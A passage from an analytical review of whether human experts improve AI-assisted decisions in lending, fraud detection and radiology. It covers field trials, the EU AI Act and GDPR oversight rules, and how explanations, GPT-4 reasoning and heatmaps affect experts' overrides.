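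In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals compared a list of features with an explanation that traces the path of the money between accounts. They rated the path explanation higher on every measure, including clarity. The merchant's analysts had also rated the information in their explanations highly, but they did not make better decisions with it.

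In *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) plan to show participants advice from a model of high or low accuracy, with or without an explanation. This design can test whether explanations have a different effect when the model is poor, but the outcome they plan to measure is how much participants trust the advice.

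## The case that experts correct the model with knowledge it lacks

The fraud trials measured what analysts gain from a model, but a common argument for expert review is that experts improve decisions by adding knowledge the model lacks. A loan officer who has talked to a baker may know that last year's new debt paid for a second oven, while the credit record shows only the debt. The lender in Zhejiang brought its officers back partly for this kind of soft information.

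The argument holds only if the expert's knowledge predicts the outcome even after the model's score is known, and this condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

### The residual-information condition

Let Y = 1 if a borrower defaults, S be the model's score, and Z be what the officer knows. The officer can improve on the model only if, for some borrowers,

P(Y = 1 | S, Z) ≠ P(Y = 1 | S)

A loan officer's opinion adds to the score only if the borrowers the officer thinks well of have a different default rate from others with the same score. An applicant's income predicts repayment, but it usually adds nothing new because the score already reflects it.

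Suppose a lender earns $100 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $400 when a borrower defaults. It should lend only when the chance of default is below 20%. The model gives 100 applicants the same score, and 25 of them would default, so it recommends refusing them all. An officer phones each applicant and finds out whether a relative would help with the repayments.

| | Applicants | Would default | Default rate | Profit if approved |
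|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative would help | 40 | 4 | 10% | $2,000 |
| No help available | 60 | 21 | 35% | −$4,500 |
| All | 100 | 25 | 25% | −$2,500 |

The officer approves the 40 applicants with family support, and the lender earns an extra $2,000. That is $20 for each applicant called, so the review is worthwhile only if a call costs less than $20.

More generally, let π be the expected profit from making a loan, given the information in brackets. Refusing a loan earns nothing, so the officer's knowledge is worth

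V = E[max(0, π(S, Z))] − E[max(0, π(S))]

per applicant, where E means the average over applicants. V is zero if the model already picks up family support indirectly, for example from regular bank transfers between relatives. Both groups in the table would then default at the same rate. V is also zero if the knowledge is real but never changes a decision. If 3% of applicants with family support defaulted and 7% of those without it, the lender would approve everyone anyway.

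V is never negative, because the formula describes an officer who uses the knowledge perfectly. Real officers can do worse than the model. Each loan to an applicant without family support loses $75 on average, so an officer who lends to 27 of those 60 in the mistaken belief that they have a helpful relative loses the whole gain.

An expert can also meet the condition without private knowledge if the model makes poor use of data available to both. The condition can be met outside lending too. For example, a radiologist may know a patient's clinical history when the model has only the scan.

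### A slider for suppliers

In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta tested the argument in a randomised trial with 428 companies that ship goods before customers pay for them. These suppliers are in effect lending to their customers, usually without charging interest. All of them subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. Credit2B gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line, which is the most the supplier should let that customer owe.

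At the end of November 2018, about half the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider set to the recommended credit line. Their staff could drag it up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw the same recommendation as a fixed number. They could still depart from it, but many had internal rules that limited how far they could go, and most used the Credit2B report to document credit approvals. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report, so overrides were much easier to justify.

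Before the trial, the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended line by about 51% on average. The slider widened this gap by about 18 percentage points compared with the control group. Suppliers made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which moved credit between customers without raising total lending.

Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among suppliers without it. Their customers' average credit score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. The Experian result matters because Credit2B's own score might have risen simply because suppliers had raised the credit lines.

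The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For listed companies, and for private companies that did use social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than the control group. This fits the residual-information condition. Costello and colleagues point out that software can process soft information if it is public, so the lender's advantage lies in what only the lender and the borrower know. For example, one comment in the suppliers' files came from a customer who promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

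The slider made payment worse among customers who bought from many competing suppliers. Costello and colleagues suggest that staff accepted more risk from these customers to win sales, and they found that orders grew by 68% more for suppliers with the slider. That figure is hard to reconcile with total credit, which barely changed, and the order data include customers' own projections. Still, it is plausible that some overrides of a model trained to predict late payment are deliberate commercial choices, even if they look like errors when judged by late payment alone.

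The trial is good evidence that some lenders know useful things that a model does not, but it has limits. Both groups had some discretion, so the trial compared easy overrides with difficult ones and did not test the model on its own. Credit2B did not record how staff moved the slider, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. Two months is a short time to judge credit, and a payment a few days late is a much smaller problem than a default. The researchers also did not register their subgroups in advance, although an automated search for the largest changes in lending found similar customers.

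Lenders can now give a model far more text about a small company than they could in 2017, when Credit2B introduced its model, so there are probably fewer borrowers about whom only the supplier knows anything useful.

### What the officers in Zhejiang added

The loan officers in Zhejiang had richer soft information than a slider could provide. Each application went to a randomly chosen officer, who met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who had taken the application.

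Chen and colleagues calculated the profit on each loan and estimated what the company would have earned on the model's terms. The officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan for the model's. On average, the officers added only about 210 yuan of profit per 100,000 yuan borrowed. The amount varied greatly between loans, and officers reduced the profit on about 43% of them.

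The researchers then examined how the loans on which officers added more differed from the others. They used a language model to sort the officers' comments by topic, after research assistants had labelled 2,000 of them by hand. The table converts their results into yuan per 100,000 borrowed.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officer's added profit |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +370 |
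| Comment discusses business prospects | 14.1% | +220 |
| Comment mentions family support | 12.7% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1,000 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 12.6% | −600 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
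| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,470 |
| Officer requested documents the model had already processed | 17.6% | −480 |
| Officer decided at a peak hour | 25.6% | −230 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −380 |

Family support is worth about twice the officers' average contribution, but several of the losses are larger. Economists call the problems in the sixth to eighth rows agency problems, because the officer's interests differ from the company's. An officer might be lenient with a borrower from their home province, or approve a doubtful loan to catch up with colleagues, whose progress the company displayed on a large screen. Favouritism appears to have more than cancelled any insight that a shared home province gave officers into a borrower's character.

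Chen and colleagues read the rows on other lenders and repeated document requests as signs of automation neglect, or giving the model's advice too little weight. One officer told them that "we have better judgement than the model". Asking again for a bank statement that the model has already analysed does suggest distrust, but having several lenders is a fact about the borrower, and officers may do badly on those loans because the loans are complicated.

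Some of these results changed after July 2024, when the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of the loans they had approved. Comments about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains than before, and the losses linked to home provinces and remote areas were no longer statistically significant. But the losses linked to pressure from colleagues, automation neglect and tiredness grew. The company also separated the officers from the department that finds new borrowers at around the same time, so the new evaluations may not explain all of these changes.

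### What approved loans cannot show

The profit on the model's terms is an estimate, because nobody received those terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to repay, and would have borrowed proportionally less under the model's lower credit limit. These assumptions favour whoever lends more, because the company almost always recovers its principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying.

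Officers approved about 27% more credit than the model recommended and earned about 9% more profit. Some of that gain may not have required knowledge of the borrower, since raising every recommended amount by a quarter might also have increased profit. The calculation also doesn't deduct the officers' pay. When the researchers assumed instead that borrowers would have taken the same amount wherever the model's limit allowed it, only two of the five results on soft information remained statistically significant, but all three on agency problems did. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how agency problems impair officers' judgement than about how much their knowledge is worth.

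Loan size could also explain part of the link between long comments and higher profits. Officers write comments to justify their decisions, and an officer who wants to lend much more than the model recommends has more to justify.

The model had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans in the sample. Because officers approved these loans anyway, the researchers could see how the borrowers repaid, which most lenders never learn about people their models reject. These loans made less profit than loans that both the model and the officer approved, so the model's recommendations to reject them had some basis.

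The data contain no applications that officers refused, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping them. According to the company, officers rarely refuse a loan that the model approves. If so, the missing cases are mostly ones on which officer and model agreed, and leaving them out does little harm to the comparison. But the study then provides almost no evidence about officers who stop a bad loan. In both Zhejiang and the slider trial, the clearest use of private knowledge was to lend more to people the model undervalued. Neither study gives much support to the idea that expert review catches dangerous approvals.

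The lender could also feed the officers' comments into its scoring model and test whether they improve its predictions. Once an officer has typed that a borrower's daughters have little debt and will help, a language model can read the comment, as the researchers' method shows. The lender would still need someone to hold the meeting and judge whether the daughters mean it, but that person might not need to set the interest rate.

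### When the expert sees only what the model sees

If review is valuable because experts have private knowledge, experts without any should add little. An experiment at a large German savings bank fits that prediction. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 27 bankers advised on whether customers should invest in personal loans from an online lending platform. The bankers had the final say, but they saw only the same seven facts about each loan that the model used, including the borrower's income and occupation and the loan's purpose.

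The model was a neural network trained on about a million past loans, and it predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Each banker assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the model's risk estimate. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation out of two picked at random. Their final recommendations agreed with the model's 70% of the time, so they were not just copying it.

The bankers' final advice was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. That is a reasonable description of the result, but 27 bankers are too few to rule out a meaningful loss. The reported figures are compatible with anything from a loss of roughly 8 points to a gain of 2, and they provide no evidence that the bankers improved on the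 model.

Other research suggests that experts are usually worse than models at using recorded data. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) studied a small-business lender using all the recorded data that its officers saw. A machine learning model used these data much better than the officers, who used only a few of the facts that were useful to the model and concentrated on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow.

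This finding weakens the case for having officers re-examine the whole file. But Liu also found that officers treated the striking facts as red flags and used them to decide where to ask questions. A sudden jump in cash flow might be a poor predictor of default but still a good reason to phone the borrower. A lender that showed officers only the score, to stop them from second-guessing the model, might also remove the prompts that lead them to soft information.

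Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that automated underwriting of car loans performed better than human underwriting. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the study, the human underwriters had an incentive to set prices too low to win business, and they handled complex applications less well. The study is strong evidence against replacing the model with a person, but weaker evidence against adding a person to the model, because someone who performs worse overall may still have a useful piece of information that the model lacks. In practice, it is difficult to get officers to contribute that information and otherwise leave the score alone. None of these lending studies tested whether explanations would help officers do this, though some microloan experiments have.

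### Laws that rely on expert review

European law requires human oversight of some models whether or not the overseer has information the model lacks. The main rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

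Annex III of the Act lists the evaluation of individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 14 would therefore cover a bank's model for personal loans but not the online merchant's fraud score. It would not cover Credit2B's scores for companies either, because the listing applies only to individuals. Software that reads mammograms generally counts as high-risk too, but as a medical device.

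None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without having to comply with Article 14.

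An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether this rule covers SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores and passes them to lenders. SCHUFA makes no loans itself, so it was not obvious that it made any decisions.

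The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Michalsons. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it. The judges sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exception in German law allowed the scoring.

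After this ruling, a lender can't avoid Article 22 just by having an officer sign off on whatever the score implies. But the evidence on accuracy indicates that an officer who knows nothing beyond the file will usually make the best decisions by following the score closely, and the more closely officers follow it, the more likely it is to count as an automated decision. A lender might then encourage officers to disagree with the score more often, which could make its decisions worse. Article 14 is similarly one-sided because it warns of automation bias but not of automation neglect, which seems to have been an expensive mistake in Zhejiang.

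Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of individual recommendations, and their overrides often make decisions worse. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because having a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency that chose it shift the blame to the overseer.

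The second part of the German bank experiment gives some support to the worry about false reassurance. Yang and colleagues offered the bank's customers advice from either the model alone or a banker working with the model. Customers were more likely to follow the banker's advice, especially for risky loans, although the bankers had not made it measurably more accurate. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people found the human presence emotionally reassuring but did not think it improved the advice. Customers in the bank experiment earned more as a result because the advice was reasonably good, but the same reassurance would have cost them money if the advice had been bad.

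Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules serve purposes besides accuracy. A refused applicant may want someone to hear their side and take responsibility for the answer, and a loan officer can do both without predicting default any better than the model. Green's criticism is strongest when a regulator or company presents the overseer as a safeguard against the model's errors. He wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the job and that the proposed oversight works.

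The lending studies suggest that such evidence would compare the model alone, the officer alone and the two together on the same kind of application. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a registered trial, is designed to make that comparison with 200 loan officers and about 5,000 applications. Half the officers have access to an assistant built from general-purpose AI models and trained on the bank's past loans. The researchers will record the officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the final decision, then track how the approved loans perform. The trial is due to end in September 2027, about two months before Article 14 begins to apply to credit scoring.

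## The case that explanations help experts catch model errors

An expert who has information the model lacks still has to work out whether it matters. For example, a loan officer may know that a baker took on new debt to buy a second oven. That is a good reason to override a low score caused by the debt, but not one caused by missed payments. The officer can't tell the cause from the score alone, but could from an accurate list of the factors behind it.

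People who favour explanations argue that they help experts catch model errors. An expert who sees only a recommendation can compare it with their own conclusion, but if the two differ, they don't know which is wrong. An explanation breaks the recommendation into smaller claims, some of which the expert can check against the file or the scan. If one of these claims is false, or doesn't fit the recommendation, the expert has a specific reason to override it. On this view, an expert who is good at recognising bad reasons can catch a model's errors even if the model is better overall.

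*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found some support for this among people acting as loan officers, who decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans. Explanations that complemented private information about the borrower made their decisions more accurate, although the participants undervalued them. The participants were probably not professional lenders, since the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, describes a plan to recruit on Prolific, a website for online studies.

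Chan also found that explanations can prompt overrides without exposing errors. When explanations showed that the model penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to reject its most profitable recommendation. They may have had good moral grounds, but a trial that scores decisions by repayment would count many of those overrides as mistakes.

### When a contradiction is worth acting on

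A suspicious explanation is useful only if it appears much more often with wrong advice than with right advice. Let e be the share of cases on which the model is wrong, h the share of its wrong advice that comes with a visible contradiction, and k the share of its right advice that does. Suppose an expert normally follows the model but overrides it at every contradiction. In a yes-or-no decision, accuracy changes by

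e·h − (1 − e)·k

The first term is the errors the expert corrects, and the second is the good advice the expert rejects. The table shows 1,000 invented loan applications. The model is 90% accurate on them, and 40% of its errors come with a contradiction.

| | Contradictions in 2% of right advice | Contradictions in 5% of right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 40 | 40 |
| Right advice overturned | 18 | 45 |
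| Change in correct decisions | +22 | −5 |

Overriding helps only if h/k is greater than (1 − e)/e, where h and k are the rates of contradictions in wrong and right advice, and e is the model's error rate. For a model that is 90% accurate, contradictions have to be more than nine times as common in wrong advice as in right advice. At 95% accuracy, they have to be more than 19 times as common. So an equally good explanation can help people correct a mediocre model but do harm with a better one.

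Experts can do better than this by rechecking the case when they find a contradiction, and overriding the model only if the second look confirms the problem. This requires time and evidence to check. A fraud analyst with a minute per payment may have neither, which is one possible reason explanations made no measurable difference in the merchant's second trial.

### Loan evaluators and self-contradicting advice

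The best evidence for this mechanism in lending comes from a field experiment in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025). Human evaluators and a model assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and either saw the model's rationale or did not. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the model alone, by an amount that varied between these four conditions.

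Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the model was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the model's mistakes. Seeing its rationale made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent.

It can matter a lot which decisions evaluators override, even if the number of overrides stays the same. Suppose evaluators override the model on 60 of every 1,000 applications. If 25 of those overrides are right and 35 are wrong, the lender makes 10 fewer correct decisions than if it had always followed the model. If the rationale helps evaluators choose better, and 40 are right and 20 are wrong, the lender makes 20 more. The override rate is 6% in both cases, so a manager who monitored only that rate would miss the improvement.

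"Algorithm self-contradiction", the researchers' term for a rationale that appears inconsistent, helped evaluators decide when to disagree with the model. For example, a model might recommend refusing a shopkeeper credit while highlighting a steady income and a clean repayment record. Evaluators were more likely to disagree in such cases, and more likely to be right when they did.

With feature attribution, such a contradiction could arise because the explanation lists only a few factors. The shares SHAP assigns to all the factors always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so if the listed factors all favour the shopkeeper and the score is still poor, the unlisted ones must outweigh them, and the model may be right. Still, a recommendation that depends on dozens of small factors is probably worth checking, especially if the evaluator knows something about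 the large ones.

Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that differences between how evaluators and the model made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better joint decisions. This complicates a popular argument, which Lu himself makes in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), that people and AI should work together because their strengths and weaknesses differ. An evaluator with an unusual way of judging borrowers will often disagree with the model, but the lender gains only if those disagreements occur where the model is wrong.

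A second paper, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), suggests that evaluators need more than the explanation. Lu and Zhang ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, varying whether human evaluators took part in the decision, how much information they had, and whether they saw explanations. Only when evaluators had both extensive information and explanations did they improve on the model, with fewer borrowers defaulting than when the model decided by itself.

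It makes sense that explanations and detailed records would work together. If an explanation shows that the model penalised an applicant for irregular income, the evaluator still needs to see the income to judge whether that is fair. Without the explanation, an evaluator with hundreds of facts could check the income but would have no particular reason to start there. Having both doesn't guarantee success, though, since the merchant's fraud analysts also had detailed records alongside their explanations.

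An accurate explanation can also help experts catch errors by directing their attention. Lu and Zhang found that evaluators sometimes corrected the model by connecting a feature highlighted in the explanation with others they had overlooked. For example, an evaluator might see "three recent changes of address" among the factors, remember that the applicant works on construction sites, and conclude that the moves are normal for the job. Lu and Zhang call this "active rethinking" and found that it also narrowed gender gaps in the decisions.

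The two papers' results are compatible, though they seem to show evaluators fixing different mistakes. In Lu's account of the first, evaluators mainly stopped the lender from refusing good borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals. In the second, the default rate fell, which can happen even if evaluators don't stop any bad loans. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 people and 100 default, a rate of 10%. If evaluators also approve 100 good applicants whom the model would have refused, the same 100 defaults are spread over 1,100 borrowers, and the rate falls to 9.1%.

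The first result also depends on how the researchers identified good borrowers among people the lender would have refused, who normally leave no repayment record.

These two papers are too closely related to count as independent successes. Both list Zhang and Lu as authors, acknowledge the same Chinese research grant, and vary the amount of information and the presence of explanations. It is unclear from the abstracts whether the data overlap, and they give the direction of the effects but not their size. The manuscript number of *The Power of Disagreement* suggests a 2022 submission, which would make the model older than the publication date implies. Together the papers are decent evidence that explanations can improve overrides in microlending, but a lender couldn't use them to estimate how much it would gain.

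### Radiologists with GPT-4's reasoning

Written rationales ought to suit this mechanism better than lists of factors because they contain claims about the patient. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such rationales on 101 American radiologists in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, giving 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge and had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images each. Radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of picking from a list.

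The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group had no help from a model. The other three saw output from a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which was already old at the time of the trial. Of these three, one saw a short answer, another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

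| Radiologists saw | Number of radiologists | Gain in accuracy over no help | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 5.0 points | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 2.5 points | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns cover cases with correct and incorrect GPT-4 explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). Step-by-step reasoning's advantage over the short answer was 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2), so the true advantage could be tiny.

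Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. Consistent with this, radiologists followed only 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, but most of the wrong first choices when GPT-4 listed five diagnoses. The researchers suspect that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses.

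Comparing the reasoning with the short answer should isolate the effect of the reasoning, and this comparison gives almost no evidence that the reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. But with the reasoning, GPT-4 gave correct advice more often, and radiologists followed its correct advice more often.

The formula from the discussion of trial design, accuracy = a·R + (1 − a)·W, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With the least favourable figure for the reasoning and the most favourable one for the short answer, cases with correct advice contribute 0.80 × 90.8% = 72.6 points of accuracy with the reasoning and 0.75 × 90.1% = 67.6 points with the short answer. These cases therefore account for at least 5 of the 7.2 points, and cases in which GPT-4 was wrong account for at most about 2.

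Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than replacing it. An underwriter who rightly rejects a recommendation to refuse a loan has made the right decision, but a radiologist who rejects "lymphoma" still has to think of the correct disease. GPT-4 alone was 80% accurate and outperformed every group, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning must have been less accurate than that. Cases where GPT-4 was right contributed at least 72.6 percentage points to their accuracy, so they can have given the correct diagnosis in no more than about 37% of the cases it got wrong, even though they rejected its answer in 70% of them.

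#### Separating the reasoning from the better advice

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 80%, or one more patient out of 20. If GPT-4 misdiagnosed the same other patients under both prompts, that one patient could add at most about 4.6 points to the radiologists' accuracy, and less if some radiologists would have found the right diagnosis anyway. The better advice therefore probably explains part of the 7.2-point difference, but not all.

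Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The reasoning still raised the odds of a correct answer by about 65% compared with the short answer, with an interval from 10% to 150%. A radiologist who would be right 80% of the time with the short answer would be right about 87% of the time with the reasoning. This is the best evidence in the study that the reasoning itself helped. But the adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses alike, even though an absurd one is much easier to reject than one that is nearly right.

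They then looked only at patients for whom GPT-4's output was consistently right or consistently wrong under all three prompts. Radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The researchers point out that this check leaves out the cases in which the prompts made the most difference. Because the radiologists did so poorly when GPT-4 was wrong, accuracy this high also suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all the remaining cases. If so, the check provides almost no evidence about catching errors.

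The step-by-step answers were also longer, averaging 189 words compared with 63 for the short answers. Some of the short answers gave more than a diagnosis, adding a brief rationale or repeating parts of the case. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the model's output, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time the radiologists took, the advantage of step-by-step answers over short ones shrank to 2.5 points. Adjusting for time may remove part of the benefit, because reading an explanation carefully takes time. Length alone can't explain the advantage, because the lists of five diagnoses were even longer and helped least.

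In a cleaner trial, the model would generate the step-by-step answer once. Half the radiologists would see the full answer and the others only its final diagnosis, so both groups would receive the same diagnosis.

#### Did radiologists check the reasons?

Spitzer and colleagues found that whether an explanation was correct had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was not. If radiologists had been checking the reasoning, they should have been more suspicious when it contained mistakes.

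They may have been wise to do so. All four of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in this group came with a flawed explanation, but the reported percentages imply that eight of its 16 right diagnoses did too. Flaws were therefore only twice as common in wrong advice as in right advice. If a model is 80% accurate, that ratio would need to be more than four for overriding the model at every flaw to help.

Yet the radiologists rejected most of the wrong diagnoses and very few of the right ones, although both often had flawed explanations. They presumably relied on something other than the explanations, such as their own reading of the images. The mistakes in the four wrong cases may also have been more serious and easier to notice. Four cases are too few to tell, however many radiologists review them.

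### Heatmaps and altered advice

Explaining an AI's advice has helped people who inspect images or objects. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a large benefit from explanations in a visual inspection experiment with 48 experienced workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The workers knew the products well and could check the advice against the object in front of them. Mammograms are harder to check because the signs of cancer can be tiny or spread across several views.

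Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, searched for studies up to mid-January 2026 and found 14 that met their criteria. None tested whether explanations changed what radiologists did.

Between March and June 2024, Pesapane's group at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The radiologists read them once without AI, once with AI advice, and once with AI advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The advice used a scale like BI-RADS, the standard categories for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues published the study in May 2026 as *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*.

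The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category, which could turn "probably benign" (usually followed by an early repeat scan) into "suspicious" (usually followed by a biopsy). In half of the readings of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, and the researchers counted how often they followed it (automation bias). In the other half, the radiologists gave their own opinion first, and the researchers counted how often they abandoned a correct opinion for the wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the results.

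| Wrong advice followed | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice shown after the radiologist's own reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Less experienced radiologists benefited most from heatmaps. The two most junior readers followed 41.7% of the altered advice without heatmaps when they saw it first, and 20.0% with them. Even the most senior pair followed about one in six altered recommendations with heatmaps.

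The raw halving probably overstates the effect. For advice shown first, the table's counts imply that heatmaps cut the odds of following wrong advice by 62%, but the reduction is 44% in the researchers' adjusted model. That would lower the rate of following wrong advice from 36% to about 24%. This is still a large benefit, and much more direct evidence that explanations help experts catch errors than the GPT-4 trial provides.

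Practice may account for some of it. AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions "sequential" and lists the heatmap session last. If every radiologist followed that order, they had read each mammogram twice before they saw a heatmap. They had also spent a session with advice that was wrong in nearly a third of cases, and could have grown suspicious of it on their own. A month's break probably did little to remove that suspicion. A crossover design would have separated the effect of practice from that of the heatmaps.

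The way the researchers created the errors is probably a bigger problem. They altered the recommendations, but Grad-CAM generates its heatmaps from the model's own calculation. Unless they altered the heatmaps to match, a radiologist could see a lump highlighted beside a recommendation that understated how suspicious it was, and the heatmap would still reflect the original, correct advice. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and is more likely to agree with the wrong answer.

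Real heatmaps may also look wrong too often to serve as a warning. In the mammogram test mentioned earlier (also described in the Milan group's review), even the best method, Grad-CAM, missed the lesion in more than half of the cancers the model correctly detected. A radiologist who distrusted the model whenever the heatmap missed the lesion would therefore have doubted most of its correct detections.

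The heatmap trial also had only six readers, all at one hospital, and half of the mammograms showed cancer. The trial is a reason to test heatmaps on errors that models actually make, with more radiologists and a random order. Other medical studies have found that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive. Pesapane himself warns in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a mistaken assessment more convincing. He wants radiologists to use it as "a prompt to look again, never as reassurance".

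## The case that explanations make wrong advice more convincing

A heatmap can reassure a radiologist about a mistaken assessment because the software draws one whether the assessment is right or wrong. Grad-CAM highlights a region for whichever label the network outputs, and SHAP divides a fraud score among the inputs even when the score is badly wrong. A language model asked to justify a diagnosis will usually produce a justification. If explanations make any advice easier to accept, experts who see them will follow more of both the right and the wrong advice.

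Some of the best-known evidence against explanations supports only the claim that they don't help experts notice bad advice, not the stronger claim that they make it more convincing. Critics often conflate the two. An explanation that doesn't help wastes a few seconds and some screen space, but one that makes wrong advice more convincing leaves reviewers worse at their jobs.

### A better average with fewer errors caught

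Average accuracy can rise while experts catch fewer errors, as the discussion of trial design showed. In the invented example below, the model is 90% accurate, and explanations raise experts' accuracy by 4 percentage points when its advice is right but lower it by 20 when the advice is wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 900) | 837 | 873 |
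| Wrong advice corrected (of 100) | 50 | 30 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 887 | 903 |

In general, if explanations add g points of accuracy on right advice and take away l points on wrong advice, and the model is right in a share a of cases, overall accuracy changes by

a·g − (1 − a)·l

In the example, overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 points. Accuracy rises whenever g/l is greater than (1 − a)/a. If the model is 90% accurate, the gain on right advice has to be only more than a ninth of the loss on wrong advice, and if it is 95% accurate, more than a nineteenth. So the more accurate the model, the more easily average accuracy can rise even when reviewers catch far fewer of its errors.

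This trade increases the number of correct decisions, but it looks worse when some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose the 36 extra correct decisions are all genuine $100 payments that the online merchant's analysts would otherwise have declined. Approving them saves about $80 each, or $2,880. If the 20 errors that analysts no longer catch are all fraudulent payments of the same size, they cost about $300 each, or $6,000. The merchant would then lose about $3,120 overall, even though its analysts had become more accurate. LIME produced a similar pattern in the merchant's second trial, though it could have been chance.

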